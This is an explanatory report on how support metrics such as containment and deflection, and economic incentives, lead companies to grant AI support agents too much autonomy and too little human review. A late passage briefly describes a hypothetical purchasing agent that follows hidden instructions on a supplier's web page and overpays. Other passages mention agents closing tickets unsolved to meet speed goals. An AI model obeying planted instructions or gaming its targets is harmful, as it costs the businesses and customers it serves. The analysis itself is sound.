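# Commercial incentives and how much autonomy companies give AI agents

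## Support metrics, agent permissions and what counts as too much autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. In customer support, an agent might look up a late parcel, issue a refund or change the address on an account. The company using the agent decides its permissions and its autonomy separately. Permissions are what the agent is allowed to do in the company's systems, such as read an order or reset a password. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or reviewing what it does.

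When an agent finishes a job alone, the company doesn't have to pay a person to do it, but part of the harm from the agent's mistakes often falls on the customer or someone further away. A company may therefore gain by letting an agent act alone where a careful outsider would want a check. Customer support is a good place to test this, because support departments have counted and priced their work for decades and now judge AI agents by much the same numbers.

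### The metrics and their formulas

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Containment rate | contacts that begin with an automated system and end there without reaching a person ÷ all contacts that begin there |
| Deflection rate | expected contacts that never reach a person because self-service or automation took them ÷ all expected contacts |
| Resolution rate | contacts that end with the customer's problem solved, by a stated test ÷ all contacts |
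| Escalation rate | contacts that the automated system passes to a person ÷ all contacts that begin there |
| Average handle time | (talk time + hold time + work after the contact ends) ÷ contacts handled |
| Cost per contact | total support cost ÷ contacts handled |

*The Metric of Cost Per Contact* (Rumburg, 2021) ranks cost per contact and customer satisfaction above all other support-centre metrics. The cost includes supervisors, software, rent and training, but most of it is pay, which is why a six-minute contact can cost $4 at one centre and $9 at another. A manager who cannot change wages can still keep staff busier, shorten each contact, or keep contacts from reaching staff. Handle time measures how long contacts take, while containment and deflection measure how many never reach staff. Rumburg warns that a low cost per contact is no achievement if the centre got there by giving worse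 service.

Containment doesn't measure whether the customer's problem was solved. A customer who gives up and closes the chat in frustration counts the same as one who leaves happy, as Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article for the chatbot vendor Ada. Companies use the number anyway, mostly because it is convenient. In *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a January 2026 guest post for Call Centre Helper, the analytics vendor CallMiner observes that it is easy to count calls that weren't transferred to a person, but that confirming a problem was solved takes some work. The point holds, although CallMiner has an interest in making it because it sells tools for that work.

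Suppliers also define these metrics differently. Calabrio, which sells software to contact centres, calls an interaction contained only when the customer's issue is solved. Zendesk, a maker of support software, counts any conversation that does not end in escalation as deflected, even if it ends with the bot's default reply. Zendesk also has a stricter measure, which requires that the bot recognised a meaningful request and understood the customer's last message, and that there was no attempt at escalation. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a session counts as resolved if the customer answers yes to "Did that answer your question?" or does not answer. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, those two products compute resolution, escalation and abandonment differently. Definitions of average handle time vary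 too. The formula in the table follows *average handle time (AHT)*, a glossary entry from Genesys, another supplier, and is a mean, while the metric of the same name in a Microsoft reference list is a median. A reader can learn very little from a figure such as "70% resolution" without knowing how it was defined, and the definition matters more once a vendor charges per resolution.

To count a chat as deflection, a company has to assume that the customer would otherwise have called. Forrester's *Build The Right Chatbot Business Case* argues that this assumption is often false. Someone browsing a website may try the chat window and, finding no answer, go to a competitor without looking for the phone number. The chat may still have been worth having, but it didn't save staff a call.

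### Two bots compared

An invented example shows how far these numbers can differ from what happened. Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company in a month, and each contact costs $0.50 if a bot handles it and $8 if a person does. The company can choose between two bots that can each solve 4,500 of the 10,000 problems. Bot B hands over every customer whose problem it cannot solve. Bot A fails to hand over 2,500 of them, of whom 1,500 later call back and reach a person and 1,000 give up. Assume people solve every problem that reaches them.

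| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that end with the bot | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Problems the bot solves | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Contacts escalated to a person | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 45% |
| Cost on the dashboard | $29,000 | $49,000 |
| Cost per contact on the dashboard | $2.90 | $4.90 |
| Later call-backs | 1,500 | 0 |
| Cost including call-backs | $41,000 | $49,000 |
| Customers who give up | 1,000 | 0 |

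The dashboard shows Bot A costing $20,000 less than Bot B. But $12,000 of that difference is spent elsewhere in the budget, on 1,500 call-backs at $8 each. The remaining $8,000 is a real saving, but it comes from leaving 1,000 customers unserved and not from Bot A being better at support.

The prices are close to published ones. Microsoft puts a call handled by a person at about $5 to $10 and a session in which an AI agent resolves the request at about 50 cents. The containment rates are also realistic, at least according to Decagon, a vendor of support agents, which puts average deployments at 40–55% and the best at 70–80%. By that measure, Bot B is average and Bot A is among the best in the industry. The share of failures is somewhat high. Bot A leaves 36% of its contained contacts unsolved, whereas the highest figure Lazzaro reports, from the chatbot company Simplr, is 20% of contained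 tickets dropped because the bot didn't help.

The bot's price may not stay at 50 cents. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution in customer service, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. At $3 per solved problem, the bot's bill in the example would rise from $5,000 to $13,500. That would weaken the case for having a bot at all, but it would add the same amount to both columns, so the $8,000 gap between them would not change.

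Better bookkeeping helps less than a company might hope. Bot A's true cost is $3.57 per contact if the company counts each call-back as a new contact, and $4.10 if it counts each customer's problem once. Gladly's *What is cost per contact?* describes this effect, in which splitting customers' problems into more contacts makes an operation look more efficient. Tracking who returns within seven days, which Microsoft recommends as a test of whether the first contact worked, would catch most of the call-backs but miss the 1,000 customers who gave up and did not return. Bot A is cheaper even per solved problem, at $4.56 against $4.90, because the customers it lost would all have needed an $8 contact with a person. To find these customers, the company has to ask people whether they got what they came for, and many do not answer surveys.

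### Permissions as a ladder

Bot A raised its containment rate by refusing to let go. A company can also raise it honestly, by letting the bot do more. A bot that can only quote the refund policy has to hand over every customer who is owed a refund, however well it understands the case. This is where the support metrics start to bear on an agent's authority, and it helps to set the powers out in order:

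1. **Answer questions** from help pages and policies. A wrong answer can still cost a customer money if the customer acts on it.
2. **Read records**, such as an order history. The agent can now say where the parcel is. It can also tell the wrong person, and nobody can take a disclosure back.
3. **Make reversible changes**, like moving a delivery slot or pausing a subscription. An employee can put these right, provided somebody notices.
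4. **Move money.** The company may never recover a refund paid to a fraudster. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer is the one out of pocket.
5. **Change who controls an account**, by resetting a password or replacing the email address on file. Whoever gains control can then use everything on the lower rungs in the customer's name.

The order follows advice to product teams in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. The guide recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also recommends human oversight for cancelling orders, making payments and authorising large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. That condition matters because whoever decides when confidence has grown enough usually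 also has a cost target. Singapore's government framework for agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announced in January 2026, keeps humans ultimately accountable. It uses similar criteria to assess an agent's risk, which depends on how broad its actions are, whether anyone can reverse them and how autonomous it is, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*

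The ladder is a simplification, because a permission's scope and duration matter as well as its kind. Permission to read a million medical files is more dangerous than permission to refund $5. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the task as giving an agent enough privilege to do its job without exposing sensitive resources to excessive or indefinite risk. People commonly create indefinite risk by granting a permission for one project and never withdrawing it. The paper would have systems revoke access automatically once an agent stops meeting its standards. It would also let an agent that passes work to another agent hand over only the access that work requires.

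Suppose 1,500 of Bot B's 5,500 escalations are refund requests that it could settle if it were allowed to pay them. That one permission would raise its containment rate from 45% to 60% and cut the month's bill by $12,000, to $37,000. The new bill is less than Bot A's true cost, and no customer goes without service. The company comes out ahead as long as refund mistakes cost it less than $8 per request on average. This is a good reason to give an agent more authority, and any argument that companies grant too much has to account for it. But the $8 threshold covers only the company's own losses. Its accounts will show an overpaid refund, but a wrongly refused one may not be recorded anywhere unless the customer fights the decision.

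### Five roles for the person in charge

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, but not whether anyone checks its actions first, and companies can set the two independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. This agent has high autonomy despite its limited powers, whereas an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it stops to ask for feedback. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability, and they divide it into five levels based on the user's role.

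In this scheme, the "user" is whoever makes the request. In customer support, that would be the customer, such as someone who wants a refund for a broken kettle. But any check on the agent comes from an employee, so the scheme fits support best if the employee is treated as the user.

- **Operator.** The employee runs the case and decides on the refund. The agent finds the order or drafts a reply on request.
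- **Collaborator.** The two divide the work, and the employee can take over any part of it at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the case, and asks the employee's opinion along the way, perhaps on whether the photograph really shows a broken kettle.
- **Approver.** The agent does everything itself and stops only when it is stuck or when it reaches an action that needs a signature, say a refund above $100.
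- **Observer.** The agent pays. The employee can read the log afterwards and can switch the agent off, and has no other means of stepping in.

Most of the argument about support agents concerns the step from approver to observer, because that step removes the last routine labor cost. Approving an agent's work takes an employee less time than handling the whole contact, but it still takes some, and this affects the metrics. Microsoft's list includes a "touchless rate", the share of transactions that an autonomous agent completes with no human intervention. A company can raise that rate overnight by removing the approver, even if the agent is no better at the job.

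A nominal approver may also provide little oversight. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approval from turning into rubber-stamping, and leave the question open. An employee who approves 400 refunds a shift and has a handle-time target to meet has good reason to click quickly. In that case, the employee is in practice an observer, even if the settings page lists them as an approver. So a company's stated level of oversight needs checking against what its reviewers do, including how often they refuse anything.

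### Too much for whom

"More autonomy than is safe" can mean more than serves the company itself or more than serves everyone affected, and people who argue about it often have different meanings in mind. In the first sense, the company has made a mistake and would do better by its own standards with more checks. In the second, the company may not have made a mistake, because it saves money and the errors harm other people.

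A simple formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) helps to pull these apart. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Unreviewed errors can feed later errors, and a factor β sets how strongly they do. The expected cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

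The first term is the bill for reviewers, which shrinks as autonomy rises. The second is the harm, which grows faster and faster. If β is zero the answer is all or nothing: review everything when h is larger than c, and otherwise review nothing. If β is above zero, the cheapest level of autonomy is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

whenever that falls between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and expected harm at 80% of the cost of a review, a* is about 0.08, so people should still look at nearly everything. Let the harm drop to a quarter of the review cost and a* reaches 1. At that point checking is a waste of money, and a careful outsider would agree. The formula is conceptual, and no data stand behind the values, so it cannot say where a real support agent sits.

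It does show that the disagreement is about what belongs in h. If h includes only the losses the company bears, a company that goes beyond a* is hurting itself. If h includes everyone's losses, it is larger, and the best level of autonomy is lower. A company can therefore be at its own optimum and well above the level that is best for everyone. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) derives this result for security breaches whose damage spreads to outsiders.

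Bot A can illustrate either meaning, depending on how much future profit the company loses per unhelped customer, which the example left out. The bot saved the company $8,000 by leaving 1,000 customers without help. If they take their business elsewhere and the company loses more than $8 of future profit on each, it has lost money overall without noticing. Suppose instead that the company loses $3 of profit per customer, and each customer loses $40 worth of time and trouble. The company still gains $5,000 and would see no reason in its accounts to change anything, even though its customers are $40,000 worse off.

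Each meaning of "too much autonomy" requires different evidence. Evidence that companies are making a mistake would come from their own accounts and from rollbacks, where a company withdraws an automated system, narrows its permissions or returns its work to people. Surveys of excess access are also relevant. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than necessary, and more than half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. Unnecessary access doesn't help an agent complete more support contacts, so it looks more like haste or carelessness than a calculated saving, although companies do save staff time by not trimming permissions. The survey collects opinions, a security vendor hosts the report, and data on access are weak evidence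 of whether a person reviews what the agent does with it.

Showing that harm falls on others requires records from outside the company: what customers lost, who reimbursed them, what courts and regulators ordered, and whether companies tightened their agents' permissions once a rule or an insurer made them pay. A company has a reason to find and stop losses of its own money, but it may carry on for years if only its customers are losing money. The absence of rollbacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent's autonomy is safe for the people it deals with.

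## Company records: how support metrics drove phone menus and chatbots

Companies were automating customer support long before AI agents could issue refunds, and they counted how many customers the automation kept from reaching staff. They began with interactive voice response (IVR), the phone menu that has callers press 1 for a balance and 2 for a lost card. Containment, as this measure is called, started with these menus, according to *What is Containment Rate?*, an explainer from the chatbot vendor My AskAI. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for this history, but suppliers of phone menus described the measure similarly. In its white paper *Measuring IVR Performance*, the phone-system supplier Tellme said businesses lacked information about their menus and so relied on "indirect metrics like containment rate" to judge the return on their investment. Tellme wanted them to count completed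 tasks instead.

Suppliers of phone menus also blurred the difference between a contained call and a solved problem. Twilio's *IVR analytics* defines the containment rate as the percentage of callers who resolve their issues without a person, but its formula counts every call handled entirely within the menu. A careful academic study may contain the same error. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examined about 1.2 million calls made over a year to a small call centre at an Israeli bank. Some 750,000 of them, or 63%, ended in the phone menu, and the paper describes 65% of customers as completing their service there. The 65% figure may be based on the calls that ended in the menu, in which case it includes callers who gave up.

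Some companies made their menus hard to leave. Interactions, a vendor that has supplied chatbot technology to Citibank, wrote that the industry had built hurdles that "nearly trap callers" to contain them. Callers responded by pressing zero or looking up ways around the menu online.

Chatbot owners then adopted containment rates too, along with the confusion about what they measure. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* describes companies proudly announcing rates of 70, 80 or even 90%. Those rates can count customers as contained even when they demanded help in words the bot didn't recognise.

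### Why managers liked containment

Phone systems record call counts and handle times automatically. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), describes how the switch logs each step of a call and how most centres summarise the logs every half hour. Managers can break many of these averages down by employee and use them to set pay. To learn whether calls solved problems, someone had to listen to a sample of them, and Gans and colleagues knew of no widespread formal scheme for managing this. Containment, the share of calls that end without reaching an employee, can be calculated from the logs alone.

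Managers can also calculate how many staff containment saves and include the saving in a budget. Staff pay made up 60–70% of a typical centre's operating costs. Gans and colleagues give the example of a centre that takes 2,850 one-minute calls every half hour, enough to keep 95 people talking constantly. The centre puts 100 people on the phones and employs 200, since each spends only half the day taking calls. If a phone menu contained another 10% of the calls, the centre would need 90 people on the phones and 180 on the payroll, working at the same pace. Cutting the average call from 60 seconds to 54 would save the same number of staff.

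### What handle-time targets did to employees

Handle time has the longer record of the two. In the first ten months of 1999, 7% of the calls that employees answered at the Israeli bank lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that in most of these calls, employees had hung up on customers to get extra rest. The centre took steps to stop this in October, and the share fell to 2%. At the centre's volumes, that is a difference of roughly 1,200 to 1,600 calls a month.

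A ten-second call still counts as a handled call, so each hang-up made the centre's average handle time look better. Brown and colleagues remark that distorted incentives, especially too much emphasis on short calls, often cause such behaviour, but they don't say that this bank had incentives like these. The case is good evidence that a handle-time average can hide terrible service, but weaker evidence that a target caused the hang-ups.

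Forrester's *Cancel The "Cost Center" Culture In Customer Service* describes how Cigna, the health insurer, measured its staff on handle time and pushed hard to reduce it. Staff tried to fit complicated problems into short calls, customers called back, and frustrated employees left. Forrester claims that the call-backs and hiring cost more than the shorter calls saved, but it gives no figures, so the claim can't be checked.

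Employees can also shorten their calls by transferring customers, who then have to start again with someone else. ICMI, a training organisation for contact centres, suggests that managers worried about transfers ask whether their scorecards overemphasise handle time. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010) drew on a study of more than 75,000 people who had used phone support or self-service. In it, 59% reported a transfer and 62% had to contact the company repeatedly about the same issue. The 59% figure doesn't separate transfers made to save time from those made because the first employee couldn't help.

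Better evidence comes from an Australian telecoms provider that removed all productivity metrics from its front-line employees' scorecards. Dixon and colleagues report that handle time then rose slightly and repeat calls fell by 58%. They don't say how common repeat calls were before the change. If 20 in every 100 calls were repeats, a 58% drop would remove about 12 of them, and the remaining calls could run about 13% longer without adding to staff's total time on the phone. The company also began judging employees by short interviews with customers, which may explain part of the drop in repeat calls.

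Bell Canada made a similar trade-off. Many customers who ordered a particular feature later called back to ask how to use it, so its employees began giving a quick tutorial before hanging up. The tutorial lengthened the first call, but together with similar changes it cut the number of calls per event by 16%. A company that looks only at the length of each call would notice the longer first calls but not the drop in repeat calls.

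### Deflection becomes a common measure

Surveys by Salesforce, which sells support software, found that the share of service organisations tracking deflection rose from 36% in 2018 to 56% in 2020 and 67% in 2022, according to its announcement *78% of Customer Service Agents Struggle with Speed vs. Quality*. The 2020 and 2022 surveys drew 7,095 and 8,050 responses, and Salesforce did not limit them to its own customers. The share of decision makers who said their organisations used chatbots also rose, from 23% in 2018 to 38% in 2020, according to Salesforce's *State of Service* (2020).

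In the 2020 edition, deflection was the least tracked of 13 metrics and was not on the list of the five most important. About 78% of organisations tracked handle time and 87% tracked customer satisfaction. Teams that rated their customers' satisfaction as excellent were more likely to track deflection than teams that rated it fair or poor. These are self-ratings, and the teams with higher ratings tracked more of almost everything, but clearly not every company that tracks deflection neglects its customers.

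Cost pressure probably explains some of the later growth. Salesforce's *State of Service* for 2022 presents deflection as a measure of efficiency that teams turned to when the economy looked uncertain. Employees seem to have felt the same pressure, as 78% said it was hard to balance speed and quality, up from 63% two years earlier. By 2025, according to the seventh edition of *State of Service*, organisations that used AI agents, or planned to use them, expected the agents to raise deflection by 18% on average, and to cut both service costs and customers' waiting time by 20%.

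### Bank chatbots and "doom loops"

Complaints from bank customers are a better guide than these numbers to what happened to customers. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reviewed how banks and other financial companies used chatbots. The ten largest US commercial banks all had one, and about 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The bureau drew on complaints it had received from customers and on published material such as press releases, market research and academic papers. It quoted around ten complaints, dated between 2020 and 2023. It did not say how many it had received or what share of conversations went wrong, so the review shows that certain failures happened but not how often.

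The bureau describes "doom loops", in which a bot repeats the same unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person, often because it can't handle the problem. One customer received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account with the company. Another was trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due. The virtual assistant kept repeating itself, and they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record.

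The CFPB writes that companies introduced chatbots "in large part to reduce the costs" of human staff. ACA International (2023), a trade association for debt collectors, reported that Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, also named cost as the reason many institutions steer people towards chatbots. The evidence on the size of the savings is poor. The CFPB writes that chatbots save $8 billion a year, about 70 cents per interaction, but its source is a 2017 forecast by Juniper Research of savings by 2022. The forecast also covered health care, as the property news site Inman noted in *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023). The bureau also suggests that some companies may like automated systems because they are less likely to waive fees, but the source it cites is an article about software that sets rents.

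Its argument about captive customers is stronger. Borrowers rarely choose the company that services their mortgage, and nobody chooses which credit bureaus keep a file on them. Where people do have a choice, they usually find out what the customer service is like only after signing up. A company in this position loses little business by offering poor support, so the savings on staff can easily look worthwhile. It might even gain from deliberately making help hard to reach, a possibility economists have modelled.

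### Shorter queues and longer opening hours

Defenders of automation can fairly argue that it gave customers things they wanted. A chatbot answers immediately, even at three in the morning, and the CFPB accepts that this may be one reason banks adopted them. Phone menus also spared staff a great deal of work. The Israeli bank never had more than 18 employees taking calls at a time, and a fifth of the callers who asked for a person gave up before reaching one. Without the menu, those employees could have faced 2.7 times as many calls, although some customers would not have called a person just to check a balance.

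In *What's wrong with IVR self-service*, Dean (2008) surveyed customers about phone menus and found that their satisfaction with a menu depended mainly on how quickly they could complete a transaction, though frustration with menus lowered their regard for the whole company. Self-service can also work very well. Dixon and colleagues report that Cisco's consumer products division raised the share of contacts handled by self-service from 30% in 2006 to 84% by 2010, and calls fell accordingly. The division did this partly by steering technical users to an online forum and everyone else to simple instructions.

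A short handle time is not bad in itself. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models call centres for food benefits in the United States, where applicants who cannot get through may lose benefits for missing a procedural step. Reducing waiting times or these denials to an acceptable level by hiring alone could require an unrealistic number of extra staff. In one centre, 50 extra staff would be enough if handling time also fell by half. Applicants would gain a lot, provided they could still complete what they called to do in the shorter call.

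A short queue does not prove that customers are getting help, because queues also shrink when people give up. Gans and colleagues point out that the average speed of answer, which call centres commonly report, leaves out the time callers spend waiting before they hang up. Automation helps customers whose problems a machine can solve. A customer with an unusual problem may also benefit from the shorter queue, but only after getting through the automated system.

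### A telecoms bot and a lost phone

Bain & Company's *When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes one such customer, named only as Rob. He lost his mobile phone, wiped it remotely and then found it again. To get help from his carrier's chatbot, he had to sign in with a code sent by text message, but his phone could not receive texts until the carrier helped him. The bot offered three options that he had already tried. When he asked for a person, it told him to sign in. He eventually reached an employee in the chat, who could not restore his service either. After two hours he went to a shop, where a technician fixed the problem in under five minutes.

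Bain concluded that the carrier had measured the bot by its deflection rate and got deflection as a result, and that better AI would raise the rate without fixing the underlying problem. This is plausible, but Bain does not name the carrier or present any of its records, and appears to infer the target from how the service behaved. Rob is also an odd example of successful deflection. He reached a person in the chat, so he would count against the bot's containment rate, and the carrier deflected him only in the sense that he never used its phone line.

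Bain contrasts the carrier with Booking.com, whose parent company says it treats service as a way to increase customers' long-term value. Its service costs per reservation fell by about 10% in a year, customer satisfaction rose, and a smaller share of customers contacted a person. The fall in contacts alone doesn't show that service improved, because a company could get the same result by hiding its phone number.

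Most company records show what a company measured and which results it was proud of. The payments company Klarna, for example, advertised its chatbot's results before returning some of the work to people. Such records seldom show that a company made it harder to reach a person because its containment rate was below target. To establish that, an outsider would need internal messages, or a company that changed the target and recorded what happened next. The Australian telecoms provider's records come closest to this kind of evidence, but its targets applied to human employees.

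Rob's problem also depended on the bot's permissions. If the bot had been able to restore his service, he might have been finished in minutes. But the sign-in step that blocked him is there to stop thieves from taking over other people's phone numbers, which they can often use to reset the owners' other passwords.

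## Economic models of why a firm may delegate too much

If a phone carrier let its bot restore service without a sign-in code, the carrier would see the savings in next month's cost per contact. Any phone number thefts that followed might take far longer to discover, and some victims would never trace them to the carrier. Economists have studied trade-offs like this for decades, mostly with human employees in mind. Their models give several reasons why a company might delegate too much authority, and one good reason why it might delegate too little.

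### Rewarding what a company can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. The bonus makes teachers work harder on the basic skills in the tests, but leaves less time for encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing, which the tests don't measure. In 1989, one South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a state test.

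In the model, the worker decides how to divide effort between the tasks, and the employer pays a wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus rate comes down to

bonus rate = B₁ − k·B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. The factor k is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one.

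Suppose a support manager who configures an AI agent is measured on cost per contact but not on account security, which includes deciding when the agent should demand more proof of identity before it resets a password. An hour spent on cutting costs is worth $100 to the company, and an hour spent on security is worth $150. If each extra hour on costs takes half an hour from security, the best bonus for that hour is $100 minus half of $150, or $25. If it takes a full hour from security, the best bonus is minus $50, which means the company should pay the manager to spend less time cutting costs. A company that pays the full $100 will get too much cost-cutting, and widening the agent's permissions is one of the easiest ways for the manager to cut costs.

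Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best even when the employer can measure one task very well. This is true if the job is worthless without a second, unmeasured task and both tasks compete for the same hours. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. The result also fits fast food, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the store loses some of its long-term value, but a hired manager doesn't, so a strong sales bonus would be riskier for the manager's employer.

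Besides adjusting pay, an employer can forbid some actions outright or put the measured and unmeasured tasks in different jobs. For an AI agent, that might mean a security team, rather than the support manager, controls whether the agent can reset passwords.

The model's weakness for this question is its assumption that the employer knows security matters and sets the bonus accordingly. Under the model, a company gives too much autonomy only if it gets this wrong or values security less than its customers do. The model's worker is also a poor stand-in for an AI agent, which has no leisure to protect and no use for a bonus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point and concludes that companies are left with human review and built-in limits. But a badly written goal can do much the same damage as a badly designed bonus. For example, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly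 may close them without solving the problem.

The theory applies more directly to the employee who is supposed to check the agent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and check the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors and doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, passing it on unchecked raises the worker's net benefit from 2.5 to 3.1 and lowers the employer's from 6.9 to 4.9. The worker judges the AI's accuracy correctly but skips the check because checking takes effort and most of the loss from errors falls on the employer.

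A company can end up with more autonomy than it wants because its own staff stop checking the AI's work. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking ability can move a worker from doing the whole task by hand to delegating all of it.

### Keeping refunds away from the front line

Refunds are a different case, because the company pays them. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that a company can profit from giving its front-line staff very little authority. In their model, these staff can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which takes time and patience, so people with small claims often give up, as do some people with false claims.

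Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds. Of these, 600 have honest claims of $10, 300 have honest claims of $60, and 100 have false claims of $60. Escalating a claim is $15 worth of trouble for the customer, and each escalated case costs the company $8 of a manager's time. The manager asks for proof, so the 100 customers with false claims don't escalate.

If the front line can pay refunds, the company pays everyone, at a cost of $30,000. If it can't, the 600 small claimants give up and only the 300 large ones persist, which costs the company $18,000 in refunds and $2,400 in managers' time. The company saves $9,600. Of the $12,000 reduction in refunds, half comes from stopping false claims and half from honest customers who gave up. The 300 who persisted also went through $4,500 worth of trouble to get money the company owed them.

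Dukes and Zhu based the model partly on interviews with call-centre managers. From 2015 they examined incentives at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and found that most had at least two levels of staff. In *Why is customer service so bad?*, they describe an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products. Its first-level staff could send a replacement or look up an order, but the centre did not let them give refunds. Customers who insisted had to call the US headquarters during business hours.

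The interviews are good evidence that companies limit front-line authority, but weaker evidence of why. A company might use two levels because experienced staff are expensive, or because it needs to stop fraud. Dukes and Zhu acknowledge the fraud explanation, but think savings on refunds can explain why the arrangement is so common. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu teaches, the findings also suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may be affected more, because complaining may be more trouble for them.

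In an article for The Conversation, Dukes and Zhu extend the argument to chatbots, which they say increasingly do the work of first-level agents. Some systems judge how angry callers are from their tone and pace, and transfer those who seem likely to stop being customers. This saves the company money on callers who stay calm.

This model predicts that a company will give a front-line bot too little power to pay refunds, which counts against the claim that cost pressure always widens an agent's authority. A company might withhold the refund permission even from a bot that never made a mistake. The earlier calculation, in which letting a bot pay 1,500 refunds saved $12,000, assumed that customers would get the refunds either way. If half of them would otherwise have given up, the company has to subtract the extra refunds from what it saves on staff.

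However, a bot with narrow permissions can still have a great deal of autonomy. For example, a bot that cannot pay refunds can still refuse them without any employee reading the refusals. Together with the pressure to cut staff time, the model suggests that companies will be careful with actions that cost them money and much less careful with actions that cost customers money, so a company could delegate both too much and too little to the same bot.

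### How much to review

A model can measure how far a company's choice is from the best one only if it includes the cost of checking. The review-cost formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this cost. Its variables are the share of actions that go unreviewed (a), the cost of one review (c), the expected harm from one unreviewed action (h), and how strongly errors spread (β). The book illustrates the spread with a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

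The cheapest level of autonomy follows in a few steps. Multiplied out, the formula gives an expected cost per action of

T(a) = c − (c − h)a + βh·a²

The slope of this curve is −(c − h) + 2βh·a. Setting the slope to zero and solving for a gives the result quoted earlier:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The coefficient on the squared term is positive when β and h are positive, so this point is a minimum. The company should review everything if the answer is below 0 and nothing if it is above 1.

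When β is 1.5, the book gives 0.78 for a low-stakes agent whose harm is "a third" of the review cost, compared with the 0.08 already mentioned for harm at 80% of that cost. The 0.78 is consistent with a ratio of 0.3, since a ratio of exactly one third would give 0.67.

The book doesn't work out what happens when the company pays only part of the harm, but one can extend its formula by replacing h with the part the company pays, its internalised harm, and solving again. In a hypothetical case, a review costs $1, the expected harm is $0.80 and β is still 1.5.

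| Share of harm the company pays | Share of actions it leaves unreviewed | Its own cost per action | Cost per action to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Three quarters | 22% | $0.96 | $1.01 |
| Half | 50% | $0.85 | $1.20 |
| A quarter | 100% | $0.50 | $2.00 |

In one economic model, a company that pays for half the harm its AI agent causes leaves half of the agent's actions unreviewed, about six times as many as would be best overall. The company stops reviewing altogether once its share of the harm falls to about 31%. If it pays for only a quarter of the harm, dropping review saves it about 44 cents per action and costs everyone else $1.44.

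A company that pays for only part of the harm its agent causes doesn't always give the agent too much autonomy. Suppose reviewing a password reset costs $1, and one reset in 1,000 is wrongful and causes a $4,000 loss, so the expected harm is $4 per reset. A company that pays a quarter of that expects to lose $1 per reset, as much as the review costs, and reviews every reset. If the expected harm is only 20 cents per reset, reviewing nothing is best for everyone. The company gives too much autonomy for actions of middling harm, and for very harmful ones only when it pays a tiny share.

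These results depend heavily on β, which nobody has measured. With h at $0.80, the best unreviewed share is 8% if β is 1.5 and 25% if β is 0.5. If β is 0.125 or less, the best share is 100%, and a company that pays for only a fraction of the harm still makes the right choice. The table therefore illustrates how the incentive works but can't be used to estimate the size of the problem.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, and the errors they miss don't spread, the best unreviewed share rises from 8% to 25%, because each review prevents less harm. Poor review therefore weakens the case for more human approval. A company whose reviewers approve everything can correctly calculate that they aren't worth their pay, even though it might do better to give them more time per case.

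It is also unrealistic to assume that a company leaves the same share of every type of action unreviewed. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that reviewers should spend their time where it improves quality most, just as a programmer checking code should spend more time on a fragile module than on a reliable one. A company that leaves 50% of actions unreviewed may be safer than one that leaves 30%, if it reviews the actions where review helps most.

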